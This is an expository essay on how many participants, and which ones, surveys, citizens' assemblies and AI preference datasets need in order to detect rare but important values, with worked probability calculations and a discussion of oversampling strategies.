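# How many people, and which people, a collective process needs to hear rare but important values

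## What it means to miss a rare value

Governments, companies and researchers often want to know what a large population cares about, but they can almost never ask everyone. So they ask some people and use their answers to represent everyone else's. A collective process is any procedure of this kind, in which organisers gather many people's judgements to guide a decision or an AI system.

Four kinds of collective process are common. In a survey, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions and use the answers to describe the whole population, usually in numbers. The standard definition, which Jansen quotes in *The Logic of Qualitative Survey Research* (2010), gives "quantitative descriptors" as the purpose of a survey.

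In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen to a few hundred residents meet for several days, listen to experts and one another, and agree on recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery (sortition), usually with quotas that keep the group similar to the population in traits such as age and sex.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Pol.is, an online deliberation platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's statements. Pol.is then picks out the statements with the broadest support.

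A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons in which people, mostly paid workers, mark which of two or more responses from an AI model they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train the model towards the kind of response people chose.

Any of these can go well by ordinary standards and still leave out something that matters a great deal to a few people.

### Values and preferences

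A preference is a comparison. Its basic form, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is that an agent A prefers X to Y. A value is one of the reasons behind such comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". In their example, someone is looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it should allow some intimacy. Both are criteria, but only intimacy is a value, because only intimacy relates to what the person cherishes.

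Taylor's way of drawing the line, as Meijer explains it in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018), can be turned into a rough test by asking what happens if the person stops caring. A person who switches from vanilla to strawberry ice cream has lost nothing, but most of us would be frightened by the change in someone who used to care about people drowning and today doesn't feel like it. The line isn't sharp, as Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote, but the test will sort most of what people say in a meeting or write on a form.

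Suppose a health service plans to replace its telephone receptionists with an automated voice line. Most callers will judge the new line by how long they wait, but a caller who stutters may judge it by whether there is time to finish a sentence in their own words. This value passes Taylor's test, because a person who stopped minding whether others let them finish would have given up something of their own dignity. *Acknowledging a Stutter Affects the Impression One Makes in a Job Interview* cites an estimate that 3 million people in the United States stutter, about 1% of the population. Not all of them will hold this value, and some fluent speakers will, so the relevant number is the prevalence of the value itself (p), the share of the population that holds it. For simplicity, this example assumes that p is one in a hundred.

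Suppose the health service polls its patients on whether they prefer the voice line or the receptionists. The caller who stutters picks the receptionists, and so do a man who likes a chat and a woman who distrusts computers. The count is accurate, but it doesn't show the value behind the caller's choice. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to preferences in general. They argue that a ranking records what someone chose but not why, and that it mixes values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Economists have ways of filtering out distorted choices, but Edelman and colleagues reply that every such filter depends on a judgement, from outside the preferences, about what counts as a distortion.

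AI researchers mostly work with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values, and found that 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined or described values only about three-quarters of the time, so the 79% is rough, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

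### What experience adds

An experiential value is one that a person holds, or can put into words, because of something they have lived through. The idea is partly that experience changes what people care about, and there is decent evidence for that. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports that values are stable for most people most of the time, but it cites earlier studies that found shifts after serious illness, migration and war. *A meaningful everyday life experienced by adults with acquired neurological impairments*, a review, found nine studies that describe changed values after strokes, brain injuries and similar conditions. In a survey of unpaid carers of palliative patients, *The Death Literacy Index* found that more than 80% strongly agreed that experiences such as loss and grief had led them to re-evaluate what was important in life. The carers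 were looking back, and their values had not been measured beforehand, so this result is better evidence of how people understand their own history than of how much their values changed.

Experience also teaches people things that others don't know. Borkman called this experiential knowledge and defined it as truth that a person learns by going through something, rather than by reasoning about it or hearing of it from others. *Exploring the value of lived experience in a mental health research centre* adopts this definition. *Being in a position to know*, also on mental healthcare, reports that many scholars find the concept's basis weak, and that people whom a single organisation employs for their experience may disagree about what they contribute.

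L. A. Paul makes a stronger claim, that some experiences teach what nobody can learn without having them. Her main example is parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarizes the replies. Harman says someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling already has evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind thinks the gap lies in how well people can imagine an experience, which is a matter of degree. Arpaly agrees that outsiders could in principle work out what an experience is like, but adds that people overrate their own imagination and then dismiss testimony, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative.

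If Harman and Kind are right, the sister of a man who stutters, or a speech therapist, could speak up for the value in the telephone example. This is why the definition includes people who can put a value into words, and it means more people might voice the value. But that doesn't help much if none of them takes part, because Arpaly's point applies to everyone else, and they won't look for a consideration that has never occurred to them.

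### Rare and important

In *Sampling Rare Populations*, a review of survey methods, Kalton and Anderson (1986) call a group rare when it makes up a small part of the population, which can mean a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth or less. The same range works for values. Whether a value is rare depends on the population. Having time to finish a sentence may be a rare concern among a city's patients but a common one in a self-help group for people who stutter.

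A rare value is often important because the stakes are high. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to what they stand to gain or lose by it. By stakes they mean effects on how well a person's life goes, and strong feelings alone don't earn extra weight. Equal votes are fine when stakes are about equal, but otherwise a majority with little at stake can impose a great loss on a minority.

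Suppose 1,000 patients vote on the voice line. It would save 990 of them a little time, worth 1 unit of well-being each. The other 10 would lose 150 units each because they would stop phoning the doctor. The line wins by head count, 990 to 10. If each vote is weighted by the voter's gain or loss, the line fails, 990 to 1,500. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that when people vote in their own interest with weights of this kind, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. Their total can also give extra weight to gains for the worse off. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, object to this way of setting the weights and defend a different one. Weighting votes by stakes also has a practical problem, because people can't weigh a stake they have never heard of.

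A value may also matter because of what its holders know. Callers who stutter could be the first to notice that the line hangs up after three seconds of silence, which would also shut out someone short of breath. The number of people matters least when a right is at issue. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat rights as the extreme case of their principle, in which only one person has a stake, as with her thoughts or her physical integrity, and she alone should decide. If patients have a right to reach a doctor, it is a problem if even one patient can't.

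Rarity doesn't make a value good. Marmor, in *Authority Equality and Democracy*, remarks that few things become good only because most people want them, and the same is true of things that hardly anyone wants. A rare response may also be a mistake. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in a survey hold the value and tick the box for it, and that 2% of the other 990 tick it by accident. That adds about 20 people, so two-thirds of the apparent holders don't hold the value. Jokers and lobbyists can show up in about the same numbers, as can the occasional person who wants callers who stutter kept off the line altogether. Organisers who detect a rare value have found something to consider, but they still have to judge whether to act on it, however large their sample.

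### Detection, estimation and influence

Organisers who worry about rare values may want to detect them, to estimate how common they are, or to have them influence the outcome. Detection means recording a value at least a stated number of times, often just once. A design that is good for one of these goals can be poor for the others.

According to Jansen, a researcher who wants to know the range of views in a population should deliberately pick people who differ, and stop when new interviews bring nothing new. A researcher who wants to know how many people hold each view needs a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and its size depends on how precise the answer has to be. A large random sample would also reveal the range, but inefficiently. Jansen's team did both kinds of research in a study of older people in Rotterdam who took tranquillisers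 for years. They interviewed 26 long-term users and 10 family doctors to learn the range of meanings and habits, and analysed a larger group of patients statistically.

His example of a stopping rule is to stop after five interviews in a row without relevant new information. That is reasonable for someone looking for people who don't fit the categories found so far. It would be a bad rule if people were picked at random, because about 95% of the time none of the five would hold a value that one person in a hundred holds.

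Kalton and Anderson distinguish estimating the size of a rare group from estimating averages within the group or across everybody. The health service might want to know how many patients need extra time to speak, how many of those have given up phoning, or what missed appointments cost per patient overall. Each estimate calls for a different allocation of effort. Fixed questions can only measure a value that someone has already detected, since nobody would otherwise know to ask about it.

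Detecting a value or estimating its prevalence doesn't ensure that it has influence. The health service may see an accurate estimate of 1% and still buy the voice line. But one persuasive member can sway an assembly, and in a trial on advice about abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues saw a value from women who had considered one rise to the top of the ranking. The aims can also conflict. If the health service recruits 50 of its 500 participants through a stuttering charity, it will almost certainly detect the value, but it will make any simple estimate of prevalence unreliable. If the participants vote, it will also give a tenth of the votes to a hundredth of the patients. Perhaps that is right, given the stakes, but the health service ought to decide it deliberately.

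### The chain of losses

A value has to get through seven steps before it shows up in a result. Its holder must be on the sampling frame, receive an invitation, be willing to come, be selected, and speak. Then somebody has to record the value correctly, and whoever writes the result has to keep it.

The sampling frame is the list or source from which organisers draw people, and anyone missing from it has no chance of being invited. Kalton and Anderson report that in the 1980s, when about 7% of American households could not be reached by telephone, samples of randomly dialled numbers under-represented deaf people and people whose chronic conditions limited their activity. A small gap overall can therefore be a large gap for one group. Who in the frame gets invited is mostly a matter of luck, but who is willing to take part is not. Kalton and Anderson describe a British postal survey that screened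 250,000 households for disability and got replies from 85.6% of them. Even with this excellent response rate, 36,000 households did not reply, while a group found in 1% of households would have accounted for only 2,500. They warn that non-respondents may include a good part of the rare group. If more people volunteer than there are seats, organisers then select a panel from the pool of volunteers.

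People who take part in a process may still hold back. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* (stammering is the British word for stuttering), participants described cutting their answers short and avoiding words they expected to stammer on. One of them, Ruby, said that when she swaps words "the essence of the story is lost". A note-taker could write down every word she says and still get the value wrong. The elicitation rate (q) is the chance that a participant who holds a value expresses it and that it enters the record. In a preference dataset, q can be close to zero even when the workers hold the value, because they can only choose between responses.

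Finally, a process can lose a rare value when it edits what participants said. On a platform that ranks statements by breadth of support, a value that one participant in a hundred holds will survive only if many of the others vote for it too.

Small losses at each stage of an assembly multiply. A hypothetical city has 500,000 adults, 5,000 of whom hold the value, and is convening an assembly of 50. The city's register lists 90% of the holders, and the organisers write to one in fifty people on it, so about 90 holders get a letter. Usually one person in twenty says yes. If holders are half as likely to, because they would have to spend a weekend speaking in public, about two will join the pool. The organisers seat one volunteer in ten, so the chance that the assembly includes a holder is about one in five. If q, the chance that a seated holder gets the value into the record, is one half, the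 chance that the value is recorded is about one in ten. If the drafters keep half of what is in the record, the chance that the final text mentions the value is about one in twenty.

Inviting and seating ten times as many people would prevent a good deal of this loss, since much of it is due to chance in small samples. It would not reach the 500 holders of the value who aren't on the register, or make the people who came more likely to speak.

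## Calculating how many participants are needed

The assembly of 50 in the hypothetical city had about a one-in-five chance of including anyone who held the value. The chance was low partly because of the register and people's reluctance to volunteer, but also because 50 people is a small sample for finding a value that one person in a hundred holds.

### Hearing a value once

Suppose organisers draw people at random from a large population in which a share p holds some value, and suppose for now that every holder who takes part mentions it. The chance that the first person drawn lacks the value is 1 − p. The chance that the first two both lack it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n people lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of hearing the value at least once is

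1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in a hundred holds a value, the chance that a group of 50 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. An assembly of that size would miss the value more often than not, even if selection were perfectly random and members never held back.

To find how many people it takes to reach 95%, set the chance of missing the value, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and take logarithms:

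n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

At p = 1% this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so organisers need 299 people.

| Prevalence (p) | People for an 80% chance | People for a 95% chance | People for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Halving the prevalence roughly doubles the number of people needed. The 95% is only a convention, and raising it to 99% takes about 50% more people, which may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so 299 people work as well for a country as for a city, as long as the population is much larger than the sample.

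The formula requires p, the prevalence of a value, but nobody knows the prevalence of a value that nobody has heard yet. Fugard and Potts (2015), who brought this calculation to interview research in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, suggest that researchers either take p from prior knowledge or set it at the prevalence of "the rarest themes considered worth uncovering". In the second case, p is a standard that organisers choose by judging the stakes, because statistics can't determine it. For example, a health service that is unwilling to miss a concern shared by one patient in a hundred sets p at 1% and recruits 299 people, which gives it at least a 95% chance of hearing any particular concern that is at least that common.

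### What silence rules out

Often the budget fixes the number of participants, and organisers want to know how rare a value could be before they would probably miss it. This is the minimum detectable prevalence, and it comes from solving the same equation for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Participants (n) | Minimum detectable prevalence | Shortcut (3/n) |
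|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

In *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, Sim, Saunders and colleagues collect rules of thumb for how many interviews to conduct, including Adler and Adler's range of 12 to 60. By the figures above, even 60 people drawn at random would reliably include only the values that at least one person in twenty holds.

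The shortcut is also useful once a process is over. If n people took part and none mentioned a value, its prevalence is probably below 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects. If none of 300 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its risk is 3/300, or 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes roughly 4.6.

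If 1% of people held the value, a sample of 300 would contain no holder about 5% of the time, so finding none is a good reason to doubt that the prevalence is as high as 1%. The probability that it is lower isn't necessarily 95%, because that also depends on how plausible the value was to begin with. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule for assigning a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. The resulting figure can be higher than the real one because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

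When a value is very rare, not hearing it in a sample is very weak evidence that nobody holds it. If one person in a thousand holds a value, a random sample of 300 people will include no holder 74% of the time. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* gives an example from liver cancer. The researchers wanted splice junctions (points where a cell joins pieces of RNA) that occur in tumours but not in normal tissue, and 981 candidates seemed to be absent from normal tissue. Under the 3/n limit, the evidence of absence was strong enough for only 8 or 25 of them, depending on the comparison.

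Organizers also have to calculate the limit separately for each subgroup that matters. Suppose a health service hears from 500 patients, five of whom stutter, and nobody mentions wanting time to finish a sentence. The limit is 0.6% for all patients but 45% for patients who stutter, because the service heard from only five of them. Nearly half of the patients who stutter could hold this value, and it still wouldn't be surprising that none of the five mentioned it.

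### Holders who keep quiet

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial saw no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For values, the equivalent question is how high the elicitation rate (q) is. A randomly drawn participant adds to the record only by holding the value and also getting it recorded, and the chance of both is p × q. The formula becomes

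1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If p is 1% and q is 30%, only three participants in a thousand will mention the value, and organisers need 998 people for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once, more than three times the original 299. Hearing nothing about the value also rules out less, because the ceiling on p rises from 3/n to 3/(nq). If none of 300 participants mentions the value, its prevalence could still be 3.3%.

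Raising q from 30% to 60% would cut the number of participants needed from 998 to 498. A better interviewer or more time per person will often cost less than 500 extra participants, so organisers should probably consider these before paying for a bigger sample.

People who haven't had an experience may also speak for those who have. Sim and colleagues discuss Morse's term "shadowed data", which means what participants say about the experience of others. Suppose that for every patient who stutters and holds the value, two relatives could also put it into words. Then 3% of people could voice it, and 99 participants would be enough if everyone who could voice it did. The relatives may well be less likely to bring it up, though, in which case more participants would be needed.

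### Hearing it three times, and hearing everything

A single mention might be a joke, a slip or a note-taker's mistake. Organisers who want to hear a value three times before they count it as detected have to make it unlikely that they will hear it twice or less. That means adding up the chances of no holder, one holder and two holders:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

At p = 1%, and with everyone speaking up, the sum falls below 5% when n reaches 628. Hearing the value from at least three people therefore takes about 630 participants. That is roughly twice, rather than three times, the 299 needed to hear it from one, because a sample of 299 already contains three holders on average. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one holder, an 80% chance of at least two and a 58% chance of at least three.

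Requiring several people to report a value protects best against mistakes that different people are unlikely to make independently, so it works well when participants describe the value in their own words. If 2% of people tick the wrong box on a form, about a dozen people in a sample of 628 will appear to hold a value they don't, and a threshold of three reports won't filter out the error.

The calculations so far are about one particular value, but a population may hold many rare values. If there are 100 of them, each with a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of catching any given one and will still miss about five on average. To be 95% sure of missing none, organisers can use the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances of each failure. Here they need

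100 × (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives 757 people. The bound holds however the values overlap. If they are independent of one another, the exact answer is 754, so the bound wastes three people. If the same people held all 100 values, 299 would be enough.

Nobody knows how many unheard values there are, but guessing high adds relatively few participants. Planning for 1,000 values instead of 100 raises the number of people needed only from 757 to 986. Low elicitation raises it far more. To hear each of 100 values three times when q is 30%, organisers would need about 4,000 people.

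### The familiar sample of 385

People who commission surveys often aim for about 385 respondents, because that number gives a margin of error of five percentage points either way. It comes from a different formula:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the average. The two 0.5s stand for an evenly split population, which is the hardest to measure.

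This calculation shows how far the sample percentage is likely to be from the population percentage when everyone in the sample answers the same yes-or-no question. If the health service's form has no box for "time to finish a sentence" and no space for comments, q is zero, and the form will miss that value even if 385,000 people fill it in instead of 385.

With an open question, a sample of 385 people happens to do rather well. It has a 98% chance of including someone who holds a value shared by 1% of the population. If each holder has a 30% chance of voicing that value (q = 30%), the chance that it gets into the record is 69%. For a value that one person in a thousand holds, the chance is 32% even if every holder speaks up.

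The five-point margin isn't much use for rare values either. At a prevalence of 1%, the margin for 385 people shrinks to about one percentage point, which is as large as the prevalence. Measuring a 1% value to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 people. Finding out that the value exists takes only 299, so organisers who mainly want to avoid missing a value often need far fewer people than they would to measure it accurately.

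### When the formula misleads

All of these figures assume that each participant is chosen independently and at random. Sim and colleagues doubt that this holds for most interview studies. People from one community or organisation share experiences, and researchers often use snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. As a result, one participant's answers are almost certainly related to the next one's.

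The more alike the recruits within each group are, the lower the chance of hearing a rare value. Suppose 300 people arrive in 30 groups of ten friends, and within each group either everybody holds the value or nobody does. In this extreme case, the organisers have in effect made only 30 draws, and their chance of hearing a value held by 1% of people falls from 95% to 26%. If half the groups were like that and the members of the others were no more alike than strangers, the chance would be 81%. Snowballing from someone who stutters may quickly supply a second and third mention of the same value, but it leaves less room for people with values that nobody in that circle holds.

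In small populations, the formula instead gives a number that is too high, because each participant who doesn't hold the value leaves fewer people who might. If five people on a housing estate of 500 adults hold a value, 225 participants are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the formula gives 299. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with crime reports. Reports of no burglary from 99% of a population are much better evidence that there were none than the same reports from 10%.

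If only one of the 500 holds the value, though, a 95% chance of including that person requires 475 participants. This matters when rights are at stake. For example, a health service that must not shut out even one patient can't rely on a sample to find that patient. It would do better to give every patient an easy way to complain.

The calculation fails most seriously when some people have no chance of being selected. If the health service recruits participants by telephone, it will never reach patients who have stopped answering the phone because they stutter. If only those patients hold the value, p is zero among the people the service can select, and the chance of including someone who holds it, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is zero for every n. Ten thousand interviews would lower the ceiling to 0.03%, but that ceiling would apply only to people who answer the phone.

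Reluctance is less of an obstacle, because organisers can compensate for it by recruiting more participants. If holders are half as likely as others to accept an invitation, they make up about 0.5% of those who come instead of 1%, and organisers need 595 participants instead of 299. To make this correction, they need some idea of how reluctant the holders are.

### The dispute over themes

Fugard and Potts wrote for researchers who use thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning across interviews. They found guidelines that ranged from about 2 participants to over 400, with no clear way of choosing between them. Their tool calculates the number of participants needed from the prevalence of the rarest theme of interest, the number of times it should come up, and the desired probability of hearing it that often. If 10% of people hold a theme, 29 participants give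 an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice and a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) note in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* that Galvin applied the same reasoning to interviews in the same year as Fugard and Potts.

Researchers have since used the tool with varying care. *What influences whether parents recognise COVID-19 symptoms, request a test and self-isolate* reports a target of 14 to 20 parents, chosen to find the most prevalent themes. That aim suits such a small sample, since the minimum detectable prevalence is 19% for 14 people and 14% for 20. *Qualitative assessment of the patient experience of primary hyperoxaluria type 1*, on a rare disease, reports that 28 patients give a 90% chance of revealing any theme with a prevalence between 5% and 10%. But by the formula, the chance is only 76% at a prevalence of 5%, reaches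 90% at about 8%, and is 95% at 10%.

Critics, including Emmel (2015) in *Themes, variables, and the limits to calculating sample size in qualitative research*, objected to the whole idea. Emmel argues that the tool reduces a theme to a variable, something countable that a person either has or lacks. He says most qualitative researchers start from such descriptions and then change them as they interpret the evidence. He also finds that Fugard and Potts's paper gives four different accounts of what a theme is.

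Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, say that the tool assumes themes already exist, "like diamonds scattered in the sand", for a researcher to pick up. In their own approach, the researcher creates the themes. How often a theme comes up is then only one consideration, and a large sample can do harm if it leaves too little time for each interview. They say the tool may be of some use in "coding reliability" research, where several people apply a fixed codebook and check that they agree. Their later paper, *To saturate or not to saturate?*, questions saturation, the practice of stopping when interviews bring nothing new.

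Sim and colleagues add a more practical objection, that researchers can't know how common a theme is before they have identified it. If researchers assume a prevalence of 15%, they will recruit 19 people, but if the true figure is 10%, they will need 29. Sim and colleagues recommend giving funders a rough upper limit and settling the number during the study.

Fugard and Potts published two replies, in 2015 and 2016, but their original paper already answers some of the criticism. They present the calculation as a "pragmatic supporting tool" to use alongside other considerations, and say it should not become a ritual requirement. In a passage that Emmel quotes, they add that it makes assumptions explicit, so that the research team, reviewers and others can discuss them. The objection that prevalence is unknown is also much weaker because p can be a threshold that researchers choose. Researchers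 who want a 95% chance of hearing a theme with 15% prevalence can recruit 19 people, and can work out that their chance is 86% for a theme with 10% prevalence. The usual ways of justifying sample size are hardly more rigorous. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) examined 214 articles in three health journals and found limited justification of sample sizes, most of it based on saturation or practical constraints.

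For collective processes, the calculation is still useful despite the objection about interpretation. Analysts can't build a theme out of experiences that no participant had or knew about, and the formula gives the chance that the sample includes those experiences. But Braun and Clarke are right that someone has to decide what counts as the same value, and that decision changes p. If the health service's analysts file every remark about manners, patience and time under "respect", perhaps 30% of patients will hold that value, and nine participants will be enough to detect it. If they keep "time to finish a sentence in my own words" separate, p may be 1%, and they will need 299 participants. Organisers who report a minimum detectable prevalence should therefore also say how finely they distinguish values, because a process can easily detect "respect" and still miss that callers who stutter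 want time to finish their sentences.

Sim and colleagues report an objection from Hammersley that may matter more in practice, which is that qualitative researchers often care less about how many people they interview than about which people. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever simulated how many people researchers would need in order to hear every code (a label for a piece of information). Sim and colleagues describe a case with 101 codes and an average chance of less than 10% of observing each. Random selection took more than 1,000 people. When each new person was sure to add at least one new code, 46 were enough, and when each was the person who would add the most new codes, 20 were enough. Organisers can't choose that well, because they would have to know in advance who has something new to say. But they often have some idea of which experiences their sample lacks, and even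 a rough idea could save them hundreds of interviews.

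## Choosing whom to oversample, and by how much

Organisers often suspect that a certain experience matters to the decision. They can then oversample people who have had it, which means giving them a larger share of the places than they have of the population. To do this, they divide the population into subgroups, called strata, and draw a separate sample from each. If the number of participants is fixed, each extra place for one stratum leaves one fewer for everyone else.

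### How far to go

Suppose a health service has 100,000 patients, and 1,000 of them want to be given time to finish their sentences on the telephone. Its records list 5,000 patients who have some difficulty speaking, including 500 of the 1,000 who want this time. So 10% of the listed patients hold this value, compared with about 0.53% of the other 95,000. The service can recruit 200 participants.

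A proportional sample takes 10 people from the stratum and 190 from everyone else. If every holder speaks up, the chance of missing the value is

0.9¹⁰ × (1 − 500/95,000)¹⁹⁰ = 0.349 × 0.367 = 0.128

or about 13%. If the service takes 100 people from each group instead, the chance of missing it drops to about one in 64,000.

Now suppose 500 other patients work nights and want to phone in the evening. None of them is in the stratum, so they make up 0.53% of the patients outside it. A proportional sample misses their value 37% of the time, and the equal split misses it 59% of the time.

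| From the stratum | From everyone else | Chance of missing the speech value | Chance of missing the night workers' value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 13% | 37% | 200 |
| 20 | 180 | 5% | 39% | 195 |
| 37 | 163 | 0.9% | 42% | 178 |
| 100 | 100 | under 0.01% | 59% | 110 |

Each place moved to the stratum multiplies the chance of missing the speech value by about 0.905 and the chance of missing the night workers' value by about 1.005. The first ten places raise the chance of hearing the speech value to 95% and barely reduce the chance of hearing the night workers' value. By the fortieth, moving another place adds almost nothing to the chance of hearing the speech value but still reduces the chance of hearing the night workers' value.

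These figures depend on the guess that half the holders are in the stratum. If only 150 of the 1,000 holders are in it, the 20/180 split misses the speech value 11% of the time, which is barely better than a proportional sample.

Modest oversampling also leaves room for more than one group. The service could pick five separate strata of 5,000 patients each and take 20 people from each, which would leave 100 places instead of 150 for the remaining 75,000 patients. It would then have a 95% chance of hearing a value with the same pattern as the speech value, whichever of the five strata it was concentrated in. But the chance of missing a value that 1% of the remaining patients hold, and nobody else does, would rise from 22% to 37%.

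### Weights and effective sample size

Oversampling distorts simple counts. In the equal split, about 10 of the 100 people from the stratum hold the speech value, as does perhaps one of the 100 others, so more than 5% of participants hold a value that only 1% of patients hold. Analysts correct for this with design weights, which count each participant in proportion to the number of people they represent. Here each participant from the stratum represents 50 patients, and each of the others represents 950. With those weights, the expected estimate is 1%.

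Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one, and the usual formula for it is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the equal split, the effective sample size is 100,000² ÷ (100 × 50² + 100 × 950²), or about 110. The service pays for 200 participants but, on any question that both groups answer alike, learns about as much as it would from 110 equally weighted participants, because 100 of the 200 carry 95% of the weight. The equal split is also slightly worse than a proportional sample at estimating how common the speech value is, although it includes about five times as many people who hold that value.

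Weights matter only for estimates. A value is on the record once anyone voices it, whatever that person's weight, and weighting can't recover a value that nobody voiced. In an assembly, where members talk and vote, organisers can't easily apply weights, so oversampling a group also gives it more influence.

### When oversampling pays

Survey statisticians usually oversample for a different reason. They want to estimate an average within a rare group, such as how many calls people who stutter have given up on, and they need enough members of the group to do it. Kalton and Anderson worked out the best allocation for two strata, in which the group's rates are P₁ and P₂. If it costs the same to include a member of the group as anyone else, the sampling rate in the first stratum should be

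√(P₁/P₂)

times the rate in the second. In the health service's case this is √(10/0.526), or about 4.4, which gives the 37/163 split in the table. The square root is a compromise. Sampling the first stratum harder produces more holders per place, but the holders in the second stratum then depend on a few people with very large weights.

The rule doesn't cover how to detect a value. If the service cared only about hearing the speech value, it should take all 200 people from the stratum. The reason not to is that patients may hold other values, including ones nobody has thought of.

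Even the best allocation often gains little. Let W be a stratum's share of the population and A its share of the rare group. Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, give a formula which implies that, with equal costs, the variance (the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate) falls to

(√(A₁W₁) + √(A₂W₂))²

of what a proportional sample would give. In one of Kalton and Anderson's cases, 5% of the population belongs to the rare group, and so does half of a stratum that makes up 5% of the population. A stratum in which every second person qualifies sounds ideal. But it contains only half of the group, and the formula gives (0.158 + 0.689)², or 0.72. Oversampling therefore does about as much good as a proportional sample 39% larger. If the stratum were twice as big, with the same rate, it would contain the whole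 group and the variance would fall to 0.10. For estimating how common the group is, rather than an average within it, the figure in the first case is only 0.85.

So a stratum is worth oversampling for this purpose only if the trait is much more common there than elsewhere and most people with the trait are in it. In *Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies* (2019), Smith cites a later paper by Kalton, *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009), for both conditions. Smith also cites it for a third condition, that a full interview should not cost much more than the screening question that finds out who qualifies.

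If the third condition fails, oversampling can gain little even when the other two hold. Kalton and Chen calculated how much a survey of an American minority would gain by oversampling the census blocks where that minority is concentrated. When an interview costs the same as screening somebody out, the variance falls by 44% for a survey of Black residents and 39% for one of Hispanic residents. When an interview costs 20 times as much, the reductions are only 6% and 4%. Oversampling saves money on screening, so it saves little once interviews take up most of the budget, but the unequal weights still add as much variance as before. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who are so few that screening remains a large expense, the reduction is still 26% at the higher interview cost.

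Kalton and Anderson warn that maps also go out of date as people move after a census, usually leaving the oversampled areas less concentrated than the plan assumed. Some groups were never concentrated. In 2010, 39% of American Indians and Alaska Natives lived in blocks where they made up less than 5% of residents, and those blocks were home to 97% of the total population.

In a collective process, each person the organisers draw often costs the same, because everyone drawn takes part, whether or not they have the trait. Detection is also less demanding than estimation, because one holder can put a value on the record. That is why 20 places in the health service's stratum were enough, even though it contains only half the holders. But that one holder may not speak for the others. If patients recorded as having a speech difficulty want extra time, and those who hide their stutter want to write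 instead of phoning, a sample whose holders come from the records will probably miss the wish to write.

### Finding people when no list exists

In the example, the health service's records show who belongs to the stratum. Few experiences appear in anyone's records, so organisers usually have to search for the people who have had them.

The simplest method is screening, in which researchers ask a large sample a short question and keep those who qualify. Finding 30 people with a trait that one person in a hundred has means screening about 3,000 people, so each screening has to be cheap. Researchers can ask by post or telephone, or add the question to a survey that is already planned. Elliott's *Probability Sampling Methods for Small Populations* describes how the research organisation RAND looked for women with a painful bladder condition. A commercial survey company added a question about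 bladder symptoms to its regular telephone poll. RAND then called the households that had reported symptoms, asked more specific questions, and gave the full interview only to women who still qualified.

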